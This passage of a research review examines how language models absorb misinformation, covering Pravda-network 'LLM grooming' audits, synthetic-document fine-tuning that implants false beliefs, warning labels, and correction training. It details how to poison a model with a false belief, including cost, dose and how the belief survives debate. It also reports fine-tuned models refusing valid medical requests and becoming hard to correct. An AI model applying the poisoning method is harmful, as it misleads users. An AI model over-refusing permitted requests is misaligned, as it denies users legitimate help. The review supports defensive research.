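The most prominent suspected attempt to influence models in this way is the Pravda network. Its websites, of which there are about 150, republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza (2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network was probably trying to influence AI models more than human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

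In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in 33% of their responses. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and sells data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem it measures. It also runs regular audits on false claims in the news, including *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

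Two other tests give a more favourable picture. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, an academic audit from April 2025, put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. In the newest test, reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread.

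| Test | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, claims in the news | August 2024 | 18% repeated |
| NewsGuard, Pravda network's claims | March 2025 | 33% repeated |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids* | April 2025 | 5% repeated |
| NewsGuard, claims in the news | August 2025 | 35% repeated |
| NewsGuard, claims in the news | January 2026 | More than 28% repeated |
| NPR with NewsGuard | July 2026 | About 75% debunked |

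These figures don't form a single trend, because the tests used different claims, prompts and scoring. NPR counted a response as a success only if it corrected the story from the beginning, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. When asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The caveat that it could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

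The academic audit criticises NewsGuard's March 2025 report for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. The audit's own figure of 5% is also uncertain, because its 416 responses were repeated answers to the same 13 prompts, and different prompts could easily have changed the result.

### Did the falsehood come from training or from search?

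A chatbot that finds a Pravda article while searching can repeat its claim even if no Pravda site appeared in the model's training data, so removing those sites from the next model's training data wouldn't solve the problem. NewsGuard's audits record the final answer, which doesn't show whether the claim came from search or training data.

Web search seems to explain a good deal of the repetition. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that between the 2024 and 2025 audits, developers gave chatbots access to the web and made them less likely to decline to answer. Either change could have raised the rate of false answers without any change in what the models had learned. In the academic audit, almost all of the 34 responses that cited Pravda sites answered narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered. The audit attributes this to "data voids",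 where a search finds few reliable sources and the chatbot relies on whatever else is there.

This explanation fits the evidence better than a general corruption of the models, which should have affected broad questions too. But training could still have contributed. An obscure subject with little reliable coverage for a search engine to find also has little reliable text in a training corpus, so both explanations predict the most errors on the same questions. A better test would ask the same model the same questions with search turned off and then on.

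The stories in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and all the chatbots had web access. Some of the models had probably finished pretraining before the stories existed, so their answers would mainly reflect how well they handled search results. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. The chatbots also challenged false stories more often than the first page of ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did so less often. Bad sources still seemed to affect the answers, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers of Anthropic's Claude when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

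Other research gives better evidence that training matters in deployed models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of how government control of the media affects what models write. According to NPR, models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, and the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. Messing, one of the researchers, later gave newer models the first half of phrases from state-coordinated media. These models completed the phrases at substantially higher rates than models from 2023 and 2024, which suggests that they had memorised more of this material. A model can memorise a phrase without believing it, and a favourable answer can be true. Still, these results show that repeated text from one political source can affect finished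 commercial models.

The mix of sources varies greatly between languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. English has far more independent writing to offset any one government's account, so tests in English may underestimate the problem in other languages. A false claim can also carry over from one language to another, though less reliably. When Churina and colleagues trained models on falsehoods in English and then questioned them in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers, but they often gave confused answers rather than the false one.

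Some developers try to correct the balance by filtering. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, describes extra filtering of Russian-language text on politically sensitive topics. The developers argue that this text over-represents the Russian state's view because the law suppresses other views. Developers can also correct the balance by adding accurate text. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that models may answer questions about false stories much better once fact-checking articles are in their training data.

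## Do warning labels stop a model from absorbing a false claim?

A developer that can't filter out every falsehood could attach warning labels to the ones it finds and train on them anyway. In the most direct experiments, models trained on documents labelled as false still came to believe most of the claims in them, although they recognised the labels when asked. Labels have worked better for other purposes, such as reducing toxicity, and the differences between these cases suggest when labels might also work for misinformation.

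### Implanting a false belief

The experiments use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which researchers generate thousands of documents written as if a claim were true and train a model on them. Safety researchers use it to give models false beliefs on purpose, for example to test whether auditors can find them. Despite the "fine-tuning" in its name, SDF is a form of continued pretraining, because it trains the model to predict each next word in whole documents.

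Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model from Meta. The claims were of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the model knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science contradicts it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge contradicts it |
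| Event before the model's training data ended | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | News reports contradict it |
| Event after the data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing contradicts it |

For each claim, the team started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. In one world, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Another model listed kinds of document that might mention this, such as textbooks and news articles, then wrote and revised examples of each. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for about $80 per claim. The team mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the mixture. Belief usually appeared at 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens.

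A model might learn to repeat a sentence about cakes without using it for anything else, so the researchers also tested it indirectly. They had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The model applied the higher temperature in such tasks, and did so much more often when it was trained on more varied documents.

The beliefs also survived most challenges. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model debate it for four turns. In the Kansas debate, the opponent asked how a narrow 52–48% vote could have changed the law so quickly, and the model defended its story with details about rural turnout. A copy of Llama that received a false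 claim only in its prompt also used the claim in tasks, but often gave it up when challenged.

More reasoning did not help much. In a separate test, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B reversed its answer partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In several model families, larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

Egregiously false claims were the exception. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

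Probes of the models' activations gave mixed results. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell the two apart. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when the probes succeeded, they may have detected something other than disbelief, because the synthetic documents used unusually many words expressing surprise.

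### What the labels did

The team then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every document. The short version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. Both weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. A more conspicuous label, which described each document as a fake from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Labels in synthetic conversations, placed before either the user's question or the reply, did no better either.

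When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily noticed the warning and recognised that the content was false. Llama also rated the unlabelled documents for many of the claims as highly artificial, but learned from them anyway. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether models fail to use this ability during training, or use it and absorb the claim regardless. In people, a plain "false" label seems to roughly cancel the effect of repetition on belief.

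Other signs of unreliability also had little effect. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Clear statements of the claim and consistency between documents mattered more. If the same holds in pretraining, a model won't discount a conspiracy theory just because its promoters have no credentials.

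The researchers did prevent the belief by training the model on conversations that began with a hidden instruction. The instruction described the false story, stated that the story was false and told the model to pretend it was true. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the model no longer asserted the claim, even when the claim was plausible. Adding a similar instruction to documents instead of conversations worked for egregious claims but only partly for the rest.

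Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Alternatively, the model may have had little to learn because the instruction already contained the whole story. The longer warning label counts against this explanation, because it also summarised the story but gave no protection against plausible claims. Anthropic describes a related technique, inoculation prompting, in which telling a model to misbehave during training improves its behaviour later. Both results suggest that an instruction about how to treat a text can affect what a model learns more than a description of the text can.

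### Reading a label is different from learning from it

When a labelled document is in the prompt, the model computes its answer from both the label and the claim. During training, however, the label can affect what the model learns only by changing how well it predicts the words that follow. If the label doesn't change those predictions, the loss stays the same.

Suppose a training set contains $n$ labelled pages claiming that the Moon landings were "fake" and $m$ unlabelled pages saying that they were "real". Let $p_1$ be the model's probability of "fake" after a warning, and $p_0$ its probability of "fake" without one. Counting only that word, the loss is

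$$L = -n \log p_1 - m \log(1 - p_0).$$

If $m$ is zero, $p_0$ drops out of the formula. A model that has learned "fake, after a warning" and one that has learned just "fake" fit the data equally well, so the loss does not favour the first. With 900 labelled pages and 100 unlabelled ones, a model that ignores the label does best by giving "fake" a probability of 0.9 everywhere, for a loss of about 325. A model that uses the label can bring the loss close to zero.

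This may explain why the labels failed. In SDF, every new document about the claim carried the label, and the ordinary web pages were mostly about other things. Llama had learned the true answer in its original pretraining, but little in the new data reinforced that answer for unlabelled questions.

Another part of the SDF experiments fits this explanation. Slocum and colleagues normally mixed ordinary web pages into the training data and put a short, meaningless marker at the start of each synthetic document, which the model was not trained to predict. Models trained without the marker and the web pages tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. Using both made this much less common, but the models still asserted the claim when asked. The web pages had no marker and rarely mentioned the claim, so they taught the model not to raise the subject unprompted but did not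 teach it a different answer.

Models don't always use labels in context correctly either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two sources while ignoring the unreliable one. In one comparison, the unreliable source influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29% by GPT-4o and 24% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models a suggested answer to each multiple-choice question and told them how accurate its source supposedly was. The models shifted substantially towards the suggestion even when the source was said to be never right, or right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance.

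Newer models vary widely in how much they use information about a source's reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model followed a source's wrong answer 1.3% of the time when told the source was 20% accurate, and 58.6% of the time when told it was 90% accurate. With the same change, a Claude model's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's changed little.

A model can misjudge a source, or judge it correctly but fail to act on that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating these two failures. The SDF labels seem to have led to the second failure, since the models could tell that the documents were false.

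### A tag that makes models accept false claims

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. This would combine the convenience of a prompt with the depth of belief that SDF produces. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tag. The model learned to predict the documents but not the tag.

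They then put new false claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, but many of the results also held, usually at a lower level, for claims from two public datasets.

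This tag had the opposite purpose to a warning label, but the experiment shows that a model can learn a general rule about a tag and apply it to claims it has never seen. Training on the documents alone also affected untagged conversations, so Sutradhar and Roger added ordinary questions with no tag, answered by the original model, to confine the effect to the tag. These questions correspond to the $m$ unlabelled pages in the formula above. The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. At the lowest of three rates, training increased belief only when the claim was in the tag, while at the other two it also increased belief without the tag.

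The same study shows that a model can process a false claim differently once it has trained on it. Sutradhar and Roger translated models' intermediate activations into words and counted how many of the top ten were terms such as "false" and "wrong". The count averaged 0.53 just after the original model had read a false claim in the tag, compared with 0.007 for a true claim. In models trained by ordinary SDF, it averaged 0.006 for the false claim they had trained on and 0.32 for other false claims. These models had stopped treating the claim they had trained on as false, but could still recognise other false claims.

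Training on one false claim did have a wider effect, however. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability of each answer. Some were real, such as the Irrawaddy River, and they had invented others, such as the Ondari River. The table gives the average probability that each kind of model assigned to "real".

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
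|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 0.8% | 93.8 points |
| Ordinary SDF, one false claim per model | 96.3% | 34.3% | 62.0 points |
| Many false claims, each in the tag | 95.8% | 11.6% | 84.2 points |

The middle row averages 25 models, each trained on about 10,000 documents about a single false claim. This training made the models much more likely to accept made-up things unrelated to the claim, while their confidence in real things hardly changed. The effect was smaller for well-known fictional places and characters such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader, where the probability the models gave to "real" rose from 0.2% to 6.3%. As with the poisoned medical models, scores on standard tests hardly changed.

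It is unclear how much of the damage came from the documents being false, because the study had no matched truthful control, such as models trained on equally confident documents about obscure but real minerals and rivers. The tagged training did less harm, but it also included some true claims and ordinary questions, so the tag may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone testing a model trained on conspiracy theories should also check whether it has become more credulous about subjects outside its training.

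### Labels that have worked

Toxicity labels are the best-known success. In 2023, Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia added information about toxicity to pretraining documents. The most successful version phrased this information as an instruction, and models trained on it produced up to 61% less toxic text when prompted to avoid toxicity. That prompt, which was part of the method, triggered a way of writing that the model had learned to associate with the label. This is easier than changing what the model writes without a label.

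Labelling a document by its source doesn't require judging its content. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) credits this method with speeding up pretraining by 33%. Adding a suitable address to the prompt could also steer the finished model. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source, not from any meaning in the addresses.

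A model could therefore learn that a site is unreliable without a label, as long as other training text contradicts the site. Something like this may already happen. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that when models that process both images and text rate the credibility of eight news outlets, their ratings partly match those of a professional rating service.

The best evidence that a label can affect which claims a model absorbs comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave famous people random code names and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. The first stage of training also included questions and answers about the code names. The answers always agreed with definitions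 that had one tag (for example, xyz's occupation was "queen") and always contradicted definitions that had the other.

In the second stage, the model trained on new definitions, each marked with one of the two tags, but no questions. When the researchers later asked about the new code names without showing the tags, the model's answers showed that it had absorbed more from the definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. It grew when the tags were a more dependable guide in the first stage, and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters.

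The model still absorbed some of what the unreliable tag introduced. In one test, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. But other training data had shown the model whether definitions with the reliable and unreliable tags were correct, and the warnings in SDF had no such link to other data. The model had never had to use those warnings to predict anything, though plain English might seem clearer than a random string.

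The experiments differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| Labels | Stage | Did other training text give them a use? | Present in the main test? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity labels, 2023 | Pretraining | Yes, text of varying toxicity | Yes | Less toxic text |
| Reliability tags, Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Yes, answers that fitted or contradicted them | No | Small difference in what the model absorbed |
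| Warnings, Slocum and colleagues | SDF on a chat model | Little or none | No | Weaker belief in egregious claims only |
| Instruction to pretend, Slocum and colleagues | Fine-tuning on conversations | Little or none | No | Belief prevented |
| Claim tags, Sutradhar and Roger | Fine-tuning | Yes, ordinary questions without tags | Yes | Model accepted new false claims |

Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are absent. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with and without labels describing how each text was generated. The labels helped when later prompts without them were long enough for the model to infer the missing information, but hurt when the prompts were short. A model trained with a warning beside every conspiracy theory might likewise get less practice at recognising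 such theories from their content, and people's questions about them are often only a sentence long.

### What a pretraining experiment would have to show

No one appears to have pretrained a model on a large, labelled collection of conspiracy theories and then measured what it asserts when the label is absent. The SDF results may be too pessimistic, because they come from adding one claim at a time to a finished model. In pretraining, a famous theory such as the Moon hoax would appear alongside thousands of accurate, unlabelled pages, so training would favour using the label. An obscure rumour might have no such pages, so the label could fail as it did in SDF. On the other hand, Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated beliefs, whereas a conspiracy theory consists of many claims that support one another.

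Labelling would also miss some pages. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hoax pages and 300 accurate ones, and a developer finds and labels 800 of the hoax pages. A perfect predictor that used the labels would give the hoax a probability of 40% in unlabelled text, because 200 of the 500 unlabelled pages endorse it. Deleting the 800 pages instead would leave the same 500 pages and the same probability. Even if the labels work perfectly, the model would therefore repeat the claim as often as one trained on the filtered corpus, and any advantage of labelling has to come from what the model learns about the labelled material.

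The experiment should therefore compare labelled, filtered and unlabelled versions of the same corpus, and test whether the labelled version makes the model better at answering new conspiracy theories without making it reject true ones. Developers often split long documents before training, so a warning at the top would appear only in the first part. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* avoids this by repeating the label on every part. A developer could also replace the warning with an instruction to pretend, or with a full correction. A full correction would give the model a true answer to learn as well as a reason to doubt the false one.

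## Does training on false claims paired with corrections work?

Fine-tuning a model on false claims paired with corrections makes it reject many more false claims, including some that were not in its training data. It is much less clear that the model gets better at telling false claims from true ones, because the main experiment tested it only on false ones. In a medical experiment that also included valid requests, the fine-tuned models refused at least a quarter of the valid ones.

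People often build a false claim into a question, and a model may answer as though the claim were true. Training on false claims paired with corrections is meant to fix this common failure. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assembled 585 cancer questions that rest on a false assumption. None of the leading models at the time corrected the assumption in more than 30% of the questions.

### The immunization recipe

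The most direct proposal is "model immunization," from Raza and colleagues. Developers collect claims that fact-checkers have found false, write a correction for each, and fine-tune a model to give the correction in response to the claim. The proposal has four design rules, and the experiments tested some of them more than others.

| Rule | What it requires | Reason | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | False claims make up 5–10% of the fine-tuning data | Too many could make the model over-suspicious or weaken its other abilities | Yes, on one model |
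| Labels | Every false claim carries a "false" label and a correction | The model should not learn the claim as a fact | No |
| Quarantine | Developers store the claims apart from other training data and record their sources | False claims should not leak into ordinary training | No |
| Diversity | The claims cover many subjects and many forms of misinformation | The model should learn patterns as well as particular claims | Partly, by training on health claims alone |

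Raza and colleagues want to cover forms of misinformation such as emotional language, false balance between fringe and mainstream views, and hints that one event caused another because it came first ("Shortly after the vaccine rollout, deaths increased"). They expect developers to add "booster" rounds as new falsehoods appear.

The first version of the proposal, in 2025, included a small trial with GPT-2 XL. After training on 500 false claims with corrections, the model answered 78% of 100 misleading prompts truthfully, up from 60%, while its accuracy on ordinary trivia fell from 85% to 84%. Some of the test was easy. One of the published examples is about whether COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips, a claim that was also in the training set.

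In the 2026 revision, Raza and colleagues combined 1,611 fact-checked false claims with 30,609 truthful question–answer pairs from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The false claims made up 5% of the examples. They fine-tuned four open models on this mixture, then tested them on TruthfulQA and on 200 false claims kept out of training.

| Model | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | False claims rejected before | False claims rejected after |
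|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 38.2% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 68.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.1% | 48.3% | 43.0% | 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 55.8% | 47.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 58.2% | 51.0% | 82.5% |
| Average | 40.1% | 52.5% | 45.8% | 76.0% |

With 200 claims, chance could move any one of these rejection rates by six or seven points, so it can't explain gains of 26 to 32 points. The three larger models each rejected exactly 63 more claims after training, which is an odd coincidence given that they started at different rates.

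Raza and colleagues also varied the dose for the Mistral model. The last column shows its score on MMLU, the general exam used in the 4chan experiment.

| Dose of false claims | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

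Most of the benefit came from the first 5%. Going from 10% to 20% added little and lowered the MMLU score by almost two points, which is why the recommendation is 5–10%.

In a further test, researchers trained a model on health claims alone. The model then rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. The published results don't include rejection rates for each subject before training. If these were close to the 45.8% average for the four models, the health training also helped with politics, but less than half as much as with health.

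### What the tests leave open

The 0% row is the original Mistral model, not a matched control fine-tuned on truthful data, so part of the jump from 0% to 2% could come from fine-tuning in general. The other rows all describe fine-tuned models, so comparing them partly avoids this problem. Rejection rose by 19 points between the 2% and 10% doses, which suggests that the claim–correction pairs had a large effect of their own.

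It is harder to know what the model learned from the pairs. Every example that opened with a claim ended in a rejection, and the truthful examples were questions, so a model can fit the data perfectly by rejecting anything that looks like a claim, true or false.

If the training data had also contained 1,611 true claims with confirming replies, a model that ignored the content of the claims could do no better than give "true" and "false" a probability of one half each. Its total loss on that word would be 3,222 × ln 2, or about 2,233, while a model that could tell true claims from false ones could bring the loss close to zero. Without any true claims, both models can reach zero, so training does not favour the model that can tell the difference.

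The held-out test also can't distinguish a real skill at identifying false claims from a general habit of rejecting claims. All 200 claims were false, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. The transfer from health to politics is ambiguous too, because either the skill or the habit would carry over to a new subject.

A habit of denial can also raise scores on TruthfulQA, even though it includes true answers. Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of its true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones. Given one true and one false answer, a test-taker could pick the one that opens with a negation if only one does, and otherwise guess. If the two rates are independent, they would score about 60% without reading the questions.

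Raza and colleagues don't say which version of TruthfulQA they used. It was probably not the newer two-choice version, because their models started below the 50% expected from guessing. The original multiple-choice version sets one correct answer against four or five wrong ones, and *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* warns that a model shown all of them at once may do well by picking the odd one out.

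Users mainly need to know how often the model is right when it rejects a claim. The table is based on 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and a model that rejects 76% of the false ones, which was the average in the immunization experiment. Nobody measured how many true claims the four models reject, so the table shows results for three assumed rates.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
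|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76 | 18 | 81% |
| 10% | 76 | 90 | 46% |
| 20% | 76 | 180 | 30% |

A model that rejects 10% of true claims rejects more true claims than false ones in total. Even a 20% rate is plausible. If the original models rejected 5% of true claims, and fine-tuning changed only how readily they reject claims (their response bias) and not how well they distinguish true claims from false ones (their *d′*), they would reject about 20% of true claims after fine-tuning.

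Raza and colleagues warn that a model could start to reject true statements that resemble the falsehoods in its training, and they recommend a low dose of falsehoods partly for that reason. In their 2025 trial, many of the answers that still counted as wrong were overly cautious refusals. They acknowledge that the trial used a small model and little data, and call for larger studies.

However, a low dose may not prevent this particular problem. Answering thousands of questions about Wikipedia passages gives a model no practice at accepting a true claim. Clean data also doesn't always weaken the effect of bad data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean, contrasting examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones.

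### When researchers did test the true cases

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, measured the downsides of rejection training in medicine. They used requests that treat a drug's brand name and generic name as two different drugs, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 such requests, each paired with a reply that rejected it.

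The training carried over well to requests that were not in the training set. Given 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini rejected all of them, up from 12 before training, and gave the right reason for 79. Llama rejected 99, up from 30, and gave the right reason for 70, up from none. Both models also became more likely to reject similar requests about singers, writers and places.

The researchers then tried 20 valid requests. GPT-4o-mini refused 5 (25%) and Llama refused 8 (40%). Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance, because the models still complied with most requests and explained their refusals by saying that a request might be unrealistic. That judgment seems generous for a medical assistant. With only 20 requests, the true refusal rates are uncertain, but they are unlikely to be negligible. The models' scores on ten standard tests barely changed, so a developer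 who relied on those tests would have missed these refusals.

Research on persuasion shows more clearly why training needs true claims as well as false ones. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had pairs of models debate trivia questions and used the debates to train Llama 3.1 70B. They trained one copy only on cases where the model was right and should have kept its answer. They trained another on an equal mix of those cases and cases where the model was wrong and should have changed its answer. Both copies were trained with direct preference optimisation, as were some of the 4chan models.

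| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Adopted misinformation under pressure | Kept its correct answer in a debate | Accepted a correct answer in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained only to resist | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Trained on both | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The second model would rank first on a test that used only misinformation, but it had become almost impossible to correct and was no better than the original at defending right answers in the debates. Its accuracy on plain trivia questions averaged 44%, compared with 73% for the original, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. The balanced model scored less than eight points lower on resistance to misinformation and did much better in both kinds of debate.

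Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied how models hold out against a debating partner, which is different from judging a rumour, and they used trivia with short, agreed answers. Their results still suggest an easy way to improve immunization by adding true claims with confirming replies. The most useful additions would be true claims that sound false, such as accurate accounts of the Tuskegee study, because a model can't tell from their tone that they are true.

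### Training a model to correct before it answers

Other researchers train a model to correct a false statement and then answer a question using the correction. This is a stricter test than counting how often the model rejects false statements, because a model that makes the wrong correction will often also get the answer wrong.

Feng, Wang and colleagues tried this with mathematics in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025). They gave models problems accompanied by wrong equations, as a student might, and scored the models only on problems they could solve without the equations. To study when a correction helps, they first wrote one of the model's reasoning steps themselves. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters began its reasoning with a correct version of the equations, its accuracy rose from 38% to about 71%.

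Corrections helped less the later they came in the reasoning. In a model with a billion parameters, even a valid correction could do harm if it came after the first tenth. A model bases each step on everything before it, so by then some of its reasoning may already depend on the error.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 worked solutions that opened by correcting the user's equations.

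| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy with no equations supplied | Accuracy with wrong equations supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 85.6% |
| Original, told to correct errors | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Fine-tuned and told to correct errors | 95.7% | 95.7% |

After fine-tuning, wrong equations made almost no difference to the model's accuracy. Feng and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on ordinary solutions, but the model probably didn't just get better at mathematics in general, because its accuracy fell by more than two points when there was nothing to correct.

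Every training example contained wrong equations, so the data was one-sided in the same way as the immunization data. The fine-tuned model objected to the user's equations in every test, and with the added instruction about 80% of its corrections were right. The researchers never gave the model correct equations, so we don't know whether it would accept them or "correct" them too.

A model also needs to be able to produce the right answer. The accuracy of the Llama model with a billion parameters fell from 41% to 27% when it was told to correct errors. It often replaced a wrong equation with another wrong one.

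In *From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) included both true and false cases in their training. They took 4,000 questions from the HaluEval dataset and had a large model write a misleading version of each. They kept only versions that stayed close to the original wording and led a model to answer wrongly more than half the time. One misleading question was in which "England football game" Malcolm Smith was named most valuable player. The answer is Super Bowl XLVIII, an American football game, but a model without this training answered "FA Premier League".

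The model then learned, in three stages, to identify misleading questions, to correct them, and to answer the corrected versions. Because half of the questions were sound, a model that labelled every question misleading would have been wrong half the time in the first stage. The researchers also gave a second copy of each model ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. This is a better control than an untrained model, although the three stages may have just been more training.

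The table averages their results for four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a separate set of common-sense questions.

| Training | Accuracy on original questions | Accuracy on misleading versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| Three stages | 76.7% | 72.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely helped, while the three stages added five or six points. How a model is trained to make corrections therefore seems to matter as well as the data. But accuracy rose almost as much on the original questions as on the misleading ones, so much of the gain may have little to do with misinformation.

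Most of the improvement may have come from the first stage. On misleading HaluEval questions, accuracy for Llama 3 8B rose from 49.6% to 62.1% after it learned to detect them, to 63.0% after it learned to rewrite them, and to 66.9% after the final stage. HaluEval is a questionable benchmark, however. TurnTrout advises against using it or the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA. HaluEval's questions also came with a background passage that the models could check them against, which people who ask a chatbot about a rumour seldom provide.

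The training may also cause false alarms. After the first stage, one model flagged between 3.9% and 14.6% of the questions in standard tests as misleading. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that those tests contain flawed questions, and note that an untrained model scored one to three points higher once they removed the flagged ones. But the score could also have risen because the flagged questions were merely difficult. Someone would have to check them by hand to find out.

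### Why a corrective reply may succeed where a label fails

It may seem surprising that claim–correction pairs work at all, since warning labels did little to stop models from absorbing plausible false claims in experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Raza and colleagues rely largely on the label, arguing that a model won't take a claim as fact if the training data clearly marks it as false. The 2025 version of their paper supports this argument by citing a study of image recognition. The Slocum experiments are more relevant, and they suggest that a label alone would not be enough.

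A better explanation is that claim–correction pairs don't train the model to assert the false claim. The loss in fine-tuning normally covers only the reply, and in these pairs the reply denies the claim, so the model is never rewarded for asserting "The Moon landings were fake." Training on a labelled document also trains the model to write the false passage. Slocum and colleagues tried putting labels in conversations too, without success, but the replies in those conversations still presented the false claim as true.

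The second advantage of claim–correction pairs is that the claim itself prompts the correction. A model that learns to doubt a claim only after a warning has not learned to doubt it when users leave the warning out, as users always will. A good correction also gives the model something to say in place of the falsehood, such as that a rod, not wind, held out the flag on the Moon.

This explanation fits the results, but it rests on comparing experiments that used different models, claims and tests. To check it, researchers would need to train three copies of one model on the same false claims, giving one copy plain documents, another labelled documents and the third claim–correction pairs.

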